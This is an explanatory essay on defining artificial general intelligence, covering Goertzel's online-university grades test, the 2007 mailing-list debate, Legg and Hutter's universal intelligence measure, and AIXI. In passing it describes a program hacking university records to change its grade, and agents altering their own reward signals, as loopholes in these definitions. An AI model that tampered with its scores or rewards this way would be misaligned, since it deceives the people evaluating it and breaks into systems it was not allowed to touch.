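# Defining artificial general intelligence by chosen goals and environments

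## What a definition of general intelligence has to specify

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence serves many purposes rather than one. Researchers have used the term since the 2000s without agreeing on what a system would have to do to qualify. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field that he last updated in February 2026, still finds no consensus on how to define or measure AGI. He concludes that any claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a particular year, is a personal opinion.

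Much of the disagreement comes from the word "general". People may agree that a general system can do many tasks in many settings but have different tasks and settings in mind.

### Agents, goals and environments

A student on an online course reads the course website, watches the lectures and submits her assignments through a web form, and at the end of term she receives a grade on her transcript. AI researchers would describe this with three terms. The student is the *agent*, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Her observations are the web pages and the marker's comments, and her actions are whatever she clicks and types. The *environment* is everything she interacts with, including the lecturer, the exam software, and the keyboard and browser she uses to act. The *goal* is a rule that scores how well a series of interactions went. Here the score is the grade on her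 transcript, with an A counting for more than a C.

A goal in this sense need not match what the student wants. If she enrolled to meet people, a different rule would describe her ambitions, and she might do very well by that rule with a C. The interface is part of the environment, so moving the final exam from a web form to a hall with pens and paper changes the environment, even if every question stays the same. A computer program that earned an A through the web form might be unable to take the exam in the hall.

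Because a machine may not understand an instruction such as "get good grades", researchers often build the goal into the environment as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives along with its observations and tries to maximize over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. In each round, the agent guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. It wins both coins if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, and no strategy does better. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. An agent that keeps a tally will switch to guessing 2, while one that always guesses 1 earns an average of only 18 cents a round. With fair coins, the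 two agents would earn about the same, so their winnings would not show which one could learn.

The scoring rule also has to fix a length of time, because which agent is better can depend on how long the game lasts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 points in each, and then earns a full point every round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent leads by 90 points to 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

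### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of a *narrow* system. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue also could not apply its chess skill to any other task. Legg and Hutter even rank it below a very crude learning program in general intelligence. That program only keeps statistics on which action was rewarded after which observation. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn simple regularities in many environments where Deep Blue would learn none.

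In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2023) writes that a narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it when its task or context changes even a little, whereas human beings adapt themselves and carry what they learned in one context into the next.

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build machines with general intelligence. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe how that ambition faded. Early attempts such as the General Problem Solver fell short of their aims, and most researchers turned to problems in a single domain. Some welcomed the change because it brought theorems and hard experimental evidence. Wang and Goertzel reply that results on narrow problems brought no clear progress toward the original aim. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) makes the sharper complaint that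 in narrow AI, the intelligence that solves the problem is really the programmer's, a description that fits Deep Blue fairly well.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit it less well. Goertzel argued in 2023 that the models of that year could handle a broader range of tasks than any individual person but were still narrow, because they could not apply what they had learned to contexts very unlike their training material. Whether or not he was right about those models, his argument distinguishes two senses of "general": how many environments a system can already handle, and how far it can go beyond the familiar ones.

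Goertzel notes that any real system will be unacceptably slow at learning some things, and that real general intelligences are therefore "somewhat biased toward certain sorts of goals and environments". The same is true of people. A definition of general intelligence therefore has to specify the range of goals and environments over which a system is general.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. His definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces, required systems to be able to take over from human minds at almost every stage of "industrial or military operations". He therefore specified the settings, which many later definitions leave out.

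His usage did not catch on. The term spread from a book that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought the provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The rival phrase "strong AI" implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The book came out in the mid-2000s, and its title became the name of a research field through a workshop in 2006, a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Goertzel was never fully happy with the term. He calls "general" a problematic word because every real system will be better at some kinds of problems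 than at others.

### Seventy definitions and a summary

Legg was working with Marcus Hutter on what "intelligence" might mean. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers "70-odd" definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are of little help. The psychologist Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", for instance, leaves "abstract" to be defined. Others leave the goals open. Robert Sternberg, also a psychologist, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life, which for some people means very good grades and for others a career in basketball.

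Legg and Hutter found that the definitions on the list tend to describe intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, relate it to success at some goal, and make it depend on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

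Legg and Hutter deliberately left reasoning, planning and learning out of their definition, because such capacities matter only so far as they help an agent succeed, and a machine might succeed using capacities that humans lack. They also left out any limit on resources, although several definitions in the collection include one. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it *more* intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

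The phrase "wide range" does not specify which environments count, and Wang shows how much the possible answers differ. Some people take "general" to cover every problem that humans can solve. Others take it to cover every problem that a computer could solve in principle, including vast numbers that no human will ever meet. In Wang's own research tradition, a system only has to be able to *try* any problem that someone can represent to it. (According to Wang, no AGI researcher has proposed to build a system that solves every problem; that is a critics' caricature.) Goertzel's short definition in the collection, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", is similarly incomplete, since he does not say there which complex goals he means.

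People who agree on the list of environments must still decide how much each one counts. Suppose Ana averages 95 in mathematics and 45 in literature, while Tom averages 65 and 70. If the two subjects count equally, Ana leads by 70 to 67.5. If literature counts double, Tom leads by about 68 to 62, although neither student's ability has changed. Designers of human intelligence tests face the same choice when they decide how many logic puzzles and language questions to include, and Legg and Hutter observe that culture and values influence the decision.

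We can weight two school subjects equally, but we can't do the same for all possible environments, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if each had a weight of zero, none would count. Anyone who wants a single score therefore has to choose which environments count for more than others.

### Definitions that name a test

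One might hope to avoid all this with an *operational* definition, which uses an observable test to decide whether the term applies. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a blunt example in 1923: "Intelligence is what is measured by intelligence tests."

The most famous operational proposal for defining machine intelligence is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. If judges cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine counts as intelligent.

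In the Turing test, the goal is to pass for human and the environment is a typed conversation with a judge. That leaves much unspecified, including how long the conversation lasts, and two teams that ran what they both call the Turing test reached opposite verdicts. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave their judges five minutes. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and followed Turing's own instructions as closely as they could. Only one of their participants mistook the machine for a person, and they call claims of a pass premature. They tested an older model, GPT-4, so the time limit may explain only part of the difference.

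Legg and Hutter report the common objection that the goal of passing for human rewards humanness rather than intelligence, since a machine is more likely to pass if it makes typing errors and pretends to be slow at arithmetic. They also mention a human participant whom a judge took for a machine because she seemed to know too much about Shakespeare.

Legg and Hutter's deeper objection applies to any definition by test. Suppose mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of statistical checks. Somebody could then construct a sequence with a perfectly regular pattern that passed every check, and by definition it would be random. Similarly, a programmer could combine separate routines for number series, verbal analogies and patterns of shapes into a program that might earn a respectable IQ score while being next to useless for anything else. Legg and Hutter would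 rather define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that every practical test falls short of it. This is a strong argument against treating a test as the *meaning* of intelligence, but it is much less helpful to an engineer who wants to know whether a finished system qualifies.

### A formula or a named class

In a 2023 survey of the field, Goertzel describes a mathematical and a pragmatic approach to general intelligence, which specify the "wide range" of environments differently. The mathematical approach includes every environment that a computer could simulate and uses a formula to weight them. Legg and Hutter's own measure, universal intelligence, takes this approach and gives simpler environments more weight. The formula removes the need to decide whether chess matters more than cookery, but no one can calculate an agent's exact score.

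A *pragmatic definition* of AGI states which goals and environments matter, such as the jobs people do for pay. These goals and environments form a *goal-and-environment class*. A pragmatic definition need not be operational. For example, "can do most paid jobs" specifies a class, but someone still has to devise the test. Whoever proposes the definition also has to defend the choice of class against people who would have chosen another. Goertzel took this approach in April 2007, when he proposed good grades at online universities as an example.

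## The 2007 proposal: good grades at an online university

On April 24, 2007, a subscriber to a mailing list about advanced AI asked people building AGI what evidence they had that their designs would work. Goertzel, whose team was building a system called Novamente, answered that he had no proof, but had mathematical conjectures that looked plausible and, if true, would imply that Novamente could work. He added that the Wright brothers had not proved that their airplane would fly either.

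In the same message, Goertzel dismissed a suggestion by another subscriber, Matt Mahoney, that the real bottleneck was defining AGI. He called this a "red herring". People can argue for hours about where a cup ends and a bowl begins, or how flying differs from leaping, but he did not think the answers mattered much.

Mike Tintner strongly disagreed. He wanted a definition that would pose concrete challenges and focus the mind, as the Turing test had done, even if it was not the right one or a very good one. He had looked through Goertzel's website and papers, found no good definition, and begun to doubt the project.

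Tintner made a rough attempt of his own, suggesting that an AGI starts with an incomplete idea of how to reach its goals and makes up the rest as it goes, adding new rules and breaking old ones where it has to. His example was a robot that learns soccer from a few basic principles and a few games it has watched, gets better by playing, and then learns hockey and basketball the same way.

### Complex goals in complex environments

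Goertzel replied that he had published a definition in his 1993 book *The Structure of Intelligence*. It was essentially the same as his entry in Legg and Hutter's collection, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Goertzel (2002) explains in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent the more complex the goals it can achieve and the environments in which it can achieve them.

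He also defined complexity mathematically, in terms of patterns. A pattern in a thing is a simpler process that produces the thing, at least approximately. If a file consists of the letters "AB" repeated 5,000 times, the instruction "write AB 5,000 times" is a pattern in the file, because it is far shorter than the file and produces it exactly. A page of random letters has no such pattern, because nothing much shorter than the page will reproduce it. For Goertzel, the complexity of a thing is the amount of pattern in it, plus any further pattern that emerges when it is considered alongside other things in its environment. The random page is therefore not complex in his sense, although it is very hard to describe.

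Quantifying this requires deciding how close an approximation must be and how to measure simplicity. Goertzel conceded in 2002 that such decisions are arbitrary and that nobody had yet used the formal definition to calculate or prove anything.

In 2007 he pointed to a different problem, which was that a truly general intelligence would need infinite computing resources. His 2002 essay shows why with an AI design adapted from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. A master program records what the system has perceived and done. At every moment, it searches all possible programs up to some enormous length for a simple one that would probably have achieved the system's goals if the system had followed it in the past. The system then runs that program until the search finds a better one. Goertzel thought the whole design would take only a few hundred lines of code.

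The recipe is impractical because it requires a search through programs much longer than 100 bits at every moment. A hundred bits is only enough space for about a dozen typed characters, but there are more than a million trillion trillion different strings of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to go through them once.

Real systems have to take shortcuts, so different AGIs may be good at different things. Goertzel added that if a machine were different enough from us, we might not understand the goals that mattered most to it. This is why he thought the general theory was "just not very useful". He wrote that one has to specify particular classes of goals and environments to make it pragmatic, and gave the example of "getting good grades" as the goal and "online universities" as the environment.

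He offered the example to show Tintner what a pragmatic definition looks like, and he had not worked out the details. Connecting it to his mathematical definition would take a proof about the complexity of grades and universities, which he expected to be tedious. He also doubted that defining AGI this way would bring it much closer, although it might help researchers avoid some conceptual mistakes.

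Still, the example has advantages. Universities teach hundreds of subjects and already have a grading system, which AI researchers did not design and cannot easily adjust to suit their programs. Because the courses are online, a program can take them without a body.

### The University of Phoenix test

By the next day, subscribers were calling the idea the "University of Phoenix test", after an American university known for its online degrees. Someone had evidently taken it to be a test of passing exams, because the writer of one reply said he had "intentionally" not suggested exams alone. His version also required essays and some real-time social interaction, since some classes hold discussions online.

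James Ratcliff quoted these lines in a message without naming their writer, who was almost certainly Goertzel. The writer refers to "my version" of the test, and Ratcliff addresses his answer to someone who had been considering tests with 3D avatars, as Goertzel had. Ratcliff also copied Goertzel's original proposal underneath.

The additions make the test much harder. A program might pass a multiple-choice exam by matching each question to a sentence in the textbook, but to write an essay it has to organize an argument over several pages. In a live discussion, it has to respond to remarks its programmers could not have seen in advance, before the conversation moves on.

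Ratcliff thought the seminar discussions made the proposal a version of the Turing test. A machine that could participate competently in a seminar could converse as a human does, which he took to be Turing's central idea. He preferred this version because nobody would be typing nonsense to expose the machine.

The two tests overlap, but the goal in a seminar is to make contributions that the lecturer thinks are good, not to pass for human. A lecturer who knew that one of the students was a program could still give it an A. If she did not know, the program might also have to pass for human, because the university could expel it once she found out. Goertzel's example does not make clear which situation he had in mind.

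As an alternative, Ratcliff suggested that researchers draw up a list of 1,000 tasks of varying complexity and test each system on 100 of them. A random sample of that size would estimate a system's overall performance well. If a system could do 700 of the 1,000 tasks, its score on the sample would fall within nine points of 70 about 95% of the time. Programmers who did not know which tasks would come up could not prepare for those tasks alone.

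However, if they had seen the whole list, they could prepare for it by writing 1,000 separate routines. Sampling also doesn't help decide what goes on the list. Discussing a similar proposal for a compound test in 2011, Goertzel objected that different systems would rank first depending on how one weighted the tasks. A university catalogue has the same problem, but at least its contents and credit requirements were chosen for another purpose.

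Ratcliff admitted that he was stuck on what an AGI was supposed to do. The choice seemed to be between a single limited task and "the overwhelming goal of Everything". Goertzel's goal of getting good grades at an online university falls somewhere in between.

### Mazes, worms and partial progress

Tintner called it "absurd" to begin with a test of language. He proposed a "Neo-Maze Test", in which programmers build a robot that can run ordinary mazes. Other teams then design very different mazes, with holes in the walls, underpasses and traffic lights. The robot passes if it can adapt its rules to mazes they did not prepare it for. In another version, a program that plays Pac-Man has to cope with a different kind of maze and new predators.

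These tests are narrower than a university course because the agent only has to find its way around. But they are stricter about novelty. Tintner wanted to see the robot deal with something its makers had not foreseen, while the University of Phoenix test is based on grades, regardless of how the program acquired its abilities.

Tintner pointed out that animals could pass a test like his, and quoted Charles Darwin's 1881 book on earthworms. Darwin had watched worms plug their burrows with leaves, feathers and scraps of paper, and concluded from the way they dragged these objects in that worms have some degree of intelligence. Tintner argued that a machine capable of similar feats would have demonstrated AGI. Goertzel agreed that an artificial worm would not be easy to make, but doubted that making one would necessarily put anyone in a good position to reach human-level AGI.

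Goertzel did not think there were good general tests of partial progress, because different designs would develop along very different paths. Derek Zahn, another subscriber, found this unsatisfactory. He replied that without such tests, outsiders can only look at a program's internal structures and listen to its developers' claims about what those structures mean, and that developers are too attached to their work to judge it well.

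Four years later, in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) offered an explanation of the difficulty. They ask the reader to imagine that human-level AGI needs ten components that work together. With eight, the system is badly impaired, and with six it can hardly do anything. Suppose also that for any given task, a much simpler program can be built that does better than the six components. Then on every test of partial progress, some narrow program will beat a half-finished AGI, and the team closest to general intelligence may have the weakest results.

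Goertzel had already seen something like this with Novamente. His team spent months teaching it to play fetch, although, as he told the mailing list, there were far easier ways to make a program do that.

Goertzel and Wigmore say that they have proved nothing, and they deny that they are trying to avoid tests. But their hypothesis would be very convenient for anyone whose design was failing. If even a good design should be expected to produce poor intermediate results, those results can't show that a design is bad, and Zahn's outsiders can rely only on what the developers tell them.

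The hypothesis concerns partial progress, and the two men were less worried about tests of a finished system. They listed passing university among several goals that researchers broadly agree are sensible. But good grades could mislead too. In a discussion after the post, Goertzel said that people who do well on verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, while the programs that solved such analogies reasonably well had none of them.

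Grades raise the same question of *validity*, the degree to which a test score shows what people take it to show. An employer who sees an A in statistics assumes that the graduate can also follow instructions and notice when an answer is absurd, because people who earn an A in statistics usually can. Nobody knows in advance whether this assumption holds for a machine. A wide range of courses, with essays and discussions, gives people more chances to see it fail.

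Loosemore, a critic of Goertzel's 2007 definition, suggested in the comments on the 2011 post that researchers should also ask for a system's history. He would be impressed by a machine that made coffee in an unfamiliar house only if it had learned to do so by building on earlier skills. Goertzel thought this sensible but replied that a programmer could build in all the skills and have the machine reveal them one at a time.

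Failing the university test may not show much either. Zahn asked whether people who lived 10,000 years ago were generally intelligent. If they were, they would still have failed an online course, because they could not read. Zahn thought it fairer to ask whether such a person could pass if she were born today and educated as we are. A low grade may therefore reflect a lack of preparation, and Goertzel did not say in his example how much schooling a machine may have before it enrolls.

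### Who decides what counts as a good grade?

Richard Loosemore raised a more basic objection in 2007, arguing that the existing definitions of intelligence, including Goertzel's and Legg and Hutter's, were worthless because they depended on the word "goal". He argued that only another intelligence can say what counts as a goal. His example was "getting good grades", which he said nobody could define formally and objectively because it would take "an entire intelligence" to say what the phrase means.

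If that is right, intelligence is the ability to achieve whatever an intelligent system would classify as a goal. Loosemore thought one might as well define intelligence as whatever an intelligent system would classify as intelligence. He made the same complaint about AI textbooks that define the field in terms of agents and goals, and called the result "sham science".

Loosemore is right that the score depends on human judgment. A very simple program can read a university transcript and convert an A into a number, but the A is there because a lecturer thought an essay was well argued, and another lecturer might have given it a B.

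This does not make Goertzel's definition circular, because we can apply it without first knowing what intelligence is. We only need to know whom the university employs to mark the work, and lecturers can mark essays without a theory of intelligence. Similarly, we can define the winner of a figure-skating competition as the skater with the highest marks from the judges, even if nobody can write down exactly what the judges are looking for. These definitions do not explain intelligence or good skating, but they can identify who qualifies.

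The definition needs a rule against cheating as well as the markers' judgment. If the goal is simply the letter on the transcript, a program could succeed by breaking into the university's records and changing its C to an A, which most people would call cheating. Someone also has to interpret the rule and decide, for example, whether a program is cheating if it has memorized the textbook or searches the web during a take-home exam. Universities have committees to settle such questions for human students, but their rules are written for students with human memories.

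Six days before the exchange about online universities, Mahoney had proposed text compression as a test of AI. A program would have to compress a gigabyte of text, which he thought was about as much language as a person meets between infancy and adulthood, to roughly an eighth of its size and then restore it exactly. To compress text that well, a program has to predict what comes next about as well as people can, which Mahoney thought was equivalent to AI. This goal needs no judge, because anyone can check the result by looking at the size of the file.

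Loosemore's objection applies to grades, but it is too sweeping. He might reply that a person still had to choose compression as the goal, but people choose every unit of measurement, and that choice does not make the resulting measurements subjective.

Compression takes less judgment to score than grades do, but fewer people would accept it as a definition of intelligence. Another subscriber objected that the same knowledge can be worded in countless ways, but Mahoney's test requires a program to reproduce the exact wording, which is much harder than knowing the facts and seems to have no benefit. In the comments on his 2011 post, Goertzel added that programmers could make modest gains in compression by tinkering with existing methods, without getting much closer to AGI.

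Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn from rewards, took up the same difficulty about goals in a 2016 essay. He began with the definition of intelligence given by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on the essay, Sutton borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that having a goal depends on the relationship between a system and an observer. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, but a technician repairing it does better to think about how its parts work. Sutton counts a system as goal-seeking if it is more useful to understand it in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms.

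This supports Loosemore's claim that goals involve an observer, but it makes the claim less alarming. People can agree that it is useful to treat a thermostat as having a goal, just as they can agree on most grades. In Goertzel's example, they do not need to decide whether a program wants an A, because the examiner chooses the goal.

David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas object instead that such definitions take goals and environments as given. A student who enrolls at an online university has already decided that a degree is worth having, but she may later change her subject, or stop caring about her grades and leave to start a business. If she left, she would fail Goertzel's test, even if leaving was an intelligent choice. This is a good reason not to treat grades as the whole of intelligence. But for someone who only wants to compare two programs, a fixed goal is an advantage, because otherwise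 each program could succeed by choosing an easy goal.

### From a website to a campus

Goertzel returned to the idea in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), which proposes "Online School Tests" to measure how well AI systems succeed in existing online courses. He was more immediately interested in preschool tests for systems that control a robot or a character in a simulated 3D world. He thought a system that had learned only from text might need quite different tests. By 2011, Goertzel and Wigmore were referring to a "Robot College Student test", in which a machine goes through university and is judged exactly as a human student would be.

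Goertzel stated this version more fully in 2012, saying he would accept that we had created an AGI when a robot could enroll in a human university, take classes the same way humans do, and get its degree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes the passage in its article *What is AGI?*

The new goal of earning a degree is more definite than the old goal of getting good grades, which might mean an A in one course or a high average over four years. A degree requires a student to complete a whole program of courses. It is easier in one respect, because a robot that earned only Cs would still graduate. The skills required also depend heavily on the subject. A robot studying chemistry would have to handle glassware, while one studying history could spend most of its time reading and writing.

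The environment changes much more. On a campus, a robot has to find the lecture hall, recognize its classmates, follow what a lecturer is pointing at and work out who is speaking to whom in a noisy seminar. If it has to do a group project, the other students must be willing to work with it. Some of this is the physical adaptability that Tintner asked for in 2007.

But a campus may not test that adaptability very thoroughly. According to MIRI's article, Google's engineers made self-driving cars work partly by mapping roads in great detail beforehand, a shortcut that an AI scientist of the 1960s might not have imagined. Engineers could map a campus in the same way. Their robot might then find every classroom at one university and earn a degree there, even though it would get lost at another.

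It is also doubtful whether a robot's intelligence should depend on its body. People with severe physical disabilities earn degrees with the help of assistants and special equipment, and many graduates of online universities never visit a campus. A program that earned the same degree as these graduates, with better grades, but could not open a door would pass the 2007 test and fail the 2012 one. Opening a door seems irrelevant to whether a machine can understand chemistry or write a good history essay, but it matters a great deal if we want a machine that can take a person's place wherever people study or work.

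## Universal intelligence: a score over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion about whether passing chemistry matters more than opening doors. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) set out the framework a year before Goertzel's message about online universities. The two published their full account of *universal intelligence* in December 2007.

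### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment, and 2^(−K) is the environment's weight. We multiply the two for every environment in the class, and Σ is the sum of the results.

An agent is any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far, possibly with some randomness. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. Legg and Hutter would consider even an enormous table of stored answers highly intelligent if it did well across the whole class of environments.

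An environment is also a rule, which fixes the probability of each possible observation and reward given the history. The class contains every such rule that a computer could calculate. Coin games are in the class because a program can calculate that a fair coin lands heads with a probability of one half, even though it cannot predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter add that physicists know of no law that a computer could not simulate in this sense. If they are right, an online university and its lecturers are in the class as well.

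V needs a limit, because an agent that earned a point in every round would otherwise have an infinite total. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, for instance by reducing a reward's value by 5% for each round of delay. But at that rate the agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, and someone has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

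Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a robot that sees a ball in one of three cells, chosen at random each time, and has to press the matching button. A correct press earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so its V is 1/3. They object that environments of this kind tend to give most of their reward early, which favors hasty agents over those that take time to learn.

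The formula has no rule against cheating, so if an environment lets the agent alter its own reward, doing so counts as success. Legg and Hutter recognized in 2006 that their framework would become meaningless if agents had complete control over their rewards, and compared this to people taking drugs. They thought a separate goal system that monitors the environment and assigns rewards would be more accurate, but they left the rewards inside the environment for simplicity.

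### Why simple environments count for more

K is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A page of random letters is highly complex by this measure but not at all complex by Goertzel's, which counts patterns. The *reference machine* is the universal computer on which we measure these lengths.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024, so the first counts 128 times as much as the second.

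Suppose these are the only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one, for a score of 0.9/8, or 0.1125. Agent B earns 0.8 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one, for a score of 0.8/8 + 1/1024, or about 0.101. Agent A scores higher, even though B does nearly as well in the simple environment and far better in the complex one.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. We say 10 because "add two" is simpler. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same problem, since many environments would fit what it has seen so far.

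The simplest guess is sometimes wrong. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Whenever you say yes, he gives you the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter weight environments so that Occam's razor works on average, because they do not want a measure of intelligence to reward this kind of luck.

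The formula also ranks simple agents sensibly. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. It can rest, which earns a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing. At the top, it slides down and earns a larger reward. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that considers only its next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two rounds ahead will climb. The second agent can do whatever the first can and also plan a little, so it generally scores higher.

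### How much would a university count?

Nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of an online university. The shortest program that simulates it would have to supply all the course material and respond to essays as the lecturers would. A million bits, less than an ordinary digital photo, is probably too few for such a program. Even if it were enough, the university's weight would be 1 divided by a number with more than 300,000 digits.

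Straight As would add less than this to a student's score. An agent that failed every course would score higher than her if it did very slightly better in the 3-bit environment and matched her in all the others, so nobody could tell from the score whether either of them had passed.

Complex environments are so numerous that their combined weight might still matter. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that roughly 16 environments, with complexities of 4 bits or less, carry about 95% of the total weight, though that figure depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated 200,000 random environments on their own reference machine, and programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of them. Each symbol takes about three bits, so most of the weight was on programs much longer than 4 bits. But they had excluded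 programs that could not both read the agent's actions and write a response, which removed many of the simplest programs.

Legg and Hutter defend the measure by arguing that a very high score requires an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Nobody could prepare an agent separately for all of these, so it would need a general way of finding and using regularities. An agent with that ability ought to cope with a university too, even though the university adds almost nothing to its score.

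This is plausible for agents near the top of the scale but much less so lower down. The crude learning program that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue would not pass a single course. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all problems. They also point out that a genius who was clumsy at simple things would score badly.

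They do help the defense somewhat, because a complex environment often consists of simple ones joined together. For example, a game might have two doors, each leading to a different simple game. Describing the whole game takes about as many bits as describing both simple games, but a player who goes through one door plays only one of them. Skill at simple games would therefore be useful in many complex environments picked at random. However, a university is not a random environment, because its staff have designed the courses so that simple tricks do not earn good grades.

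It is unclear whether people would score well. Legg and Hutter expect humans to manage extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialized for information from human senses. They suggest that some learning programs might have about as much universal intelligence as a person. Because the measure allows for that result, it is a poor guide to which machines can do what graduates do, though it may be a fair measure of something else.

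### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI. He and Legg later derived the formula from the theory behind AIXI, which is why AIXI has the highest possible score.

AIXI starts by assuming it could be in any environment in the class, weighted as in the formula. As observations come in, it raises the weight of environments that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the others. Before each action, it calculates the average reward it can expect from each available action across all possible futures, and picks the action with the highest average.

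Suppose that a 3-bit environment produces random coin tosses and a 10-bit environment produces one fixed sequence of heads and tails. AIXI initially favors the random environment by 128 to 1. Each toss that matches the fixed sequence halves those odds, because a match is certain in the fixed environment and has only an even chance in the random one. After seven matches in a row the odds are level, and after ten they are 8 to 1 in favor of the fixed environment.

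No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an environment. We may keep finding shorter programs, but in general we cannot confirm that we have found the shortest. To do so, we would have to know what all the shorter programs do, and no general procedure can determine which of them will eventually finish and which will run forever. Even if we knew all the complexities, working out AIXI's expected rewards would take far too much computation.

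If later rewards count for less and less, a real agent can in principle score as close to AIXI as we like by copying enough of AIXI's first actions, perhaps a thousand or a million, from a table. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such agents exist, but there is no general way to work out what to put in the table.

### The choice of reference machine

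A program's length depends on which universal machine runs it, and there are infinitely many to choose from. Legg and Veness compare these machines to programming languages. Lisp is good at handling lists, so on a Lisp-like machine, environments built from lists have short programs and large weights. Prolog is a language for logical rules, so a Prolog-like machine gives more weight to environments with such rules.

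Legg and Hutter knew about this in 2007 and did not think it would matter much for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs through a translator. If the translator is 50 bits long, switching machines adds at most 50 bits to the complexity of any object, which is trivial for an object with a complexity of a billion bits.

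Even a few bits matter for the weights, though. In the example of agents A and B, suppose that the 3-bit environment takes 10 bits on a second machine and the 10-bit environment takes 3. Agent B now scores about 0.126 and agent A less than 0.001, so their ranking reverses even though their behavior hasn't changed.

Leike and Hutter show how bad the problem can get. For any *policy* (a rule for selecting actions, such as "do nothing") that a computer can follow, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever deviates, the reward drops to zero permanently.

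Suppose AIXI uses these weights and expects to earn 0.02 by doing nothing. If the peculiar environment has just over 99% of the weight, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it does nothing. Because it never disobeys, it never finds out that the threat was empty. In reality, acting might have earned it 0.9. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior". AIXI disobeys only if it comes to expect almost nothing from obeying.

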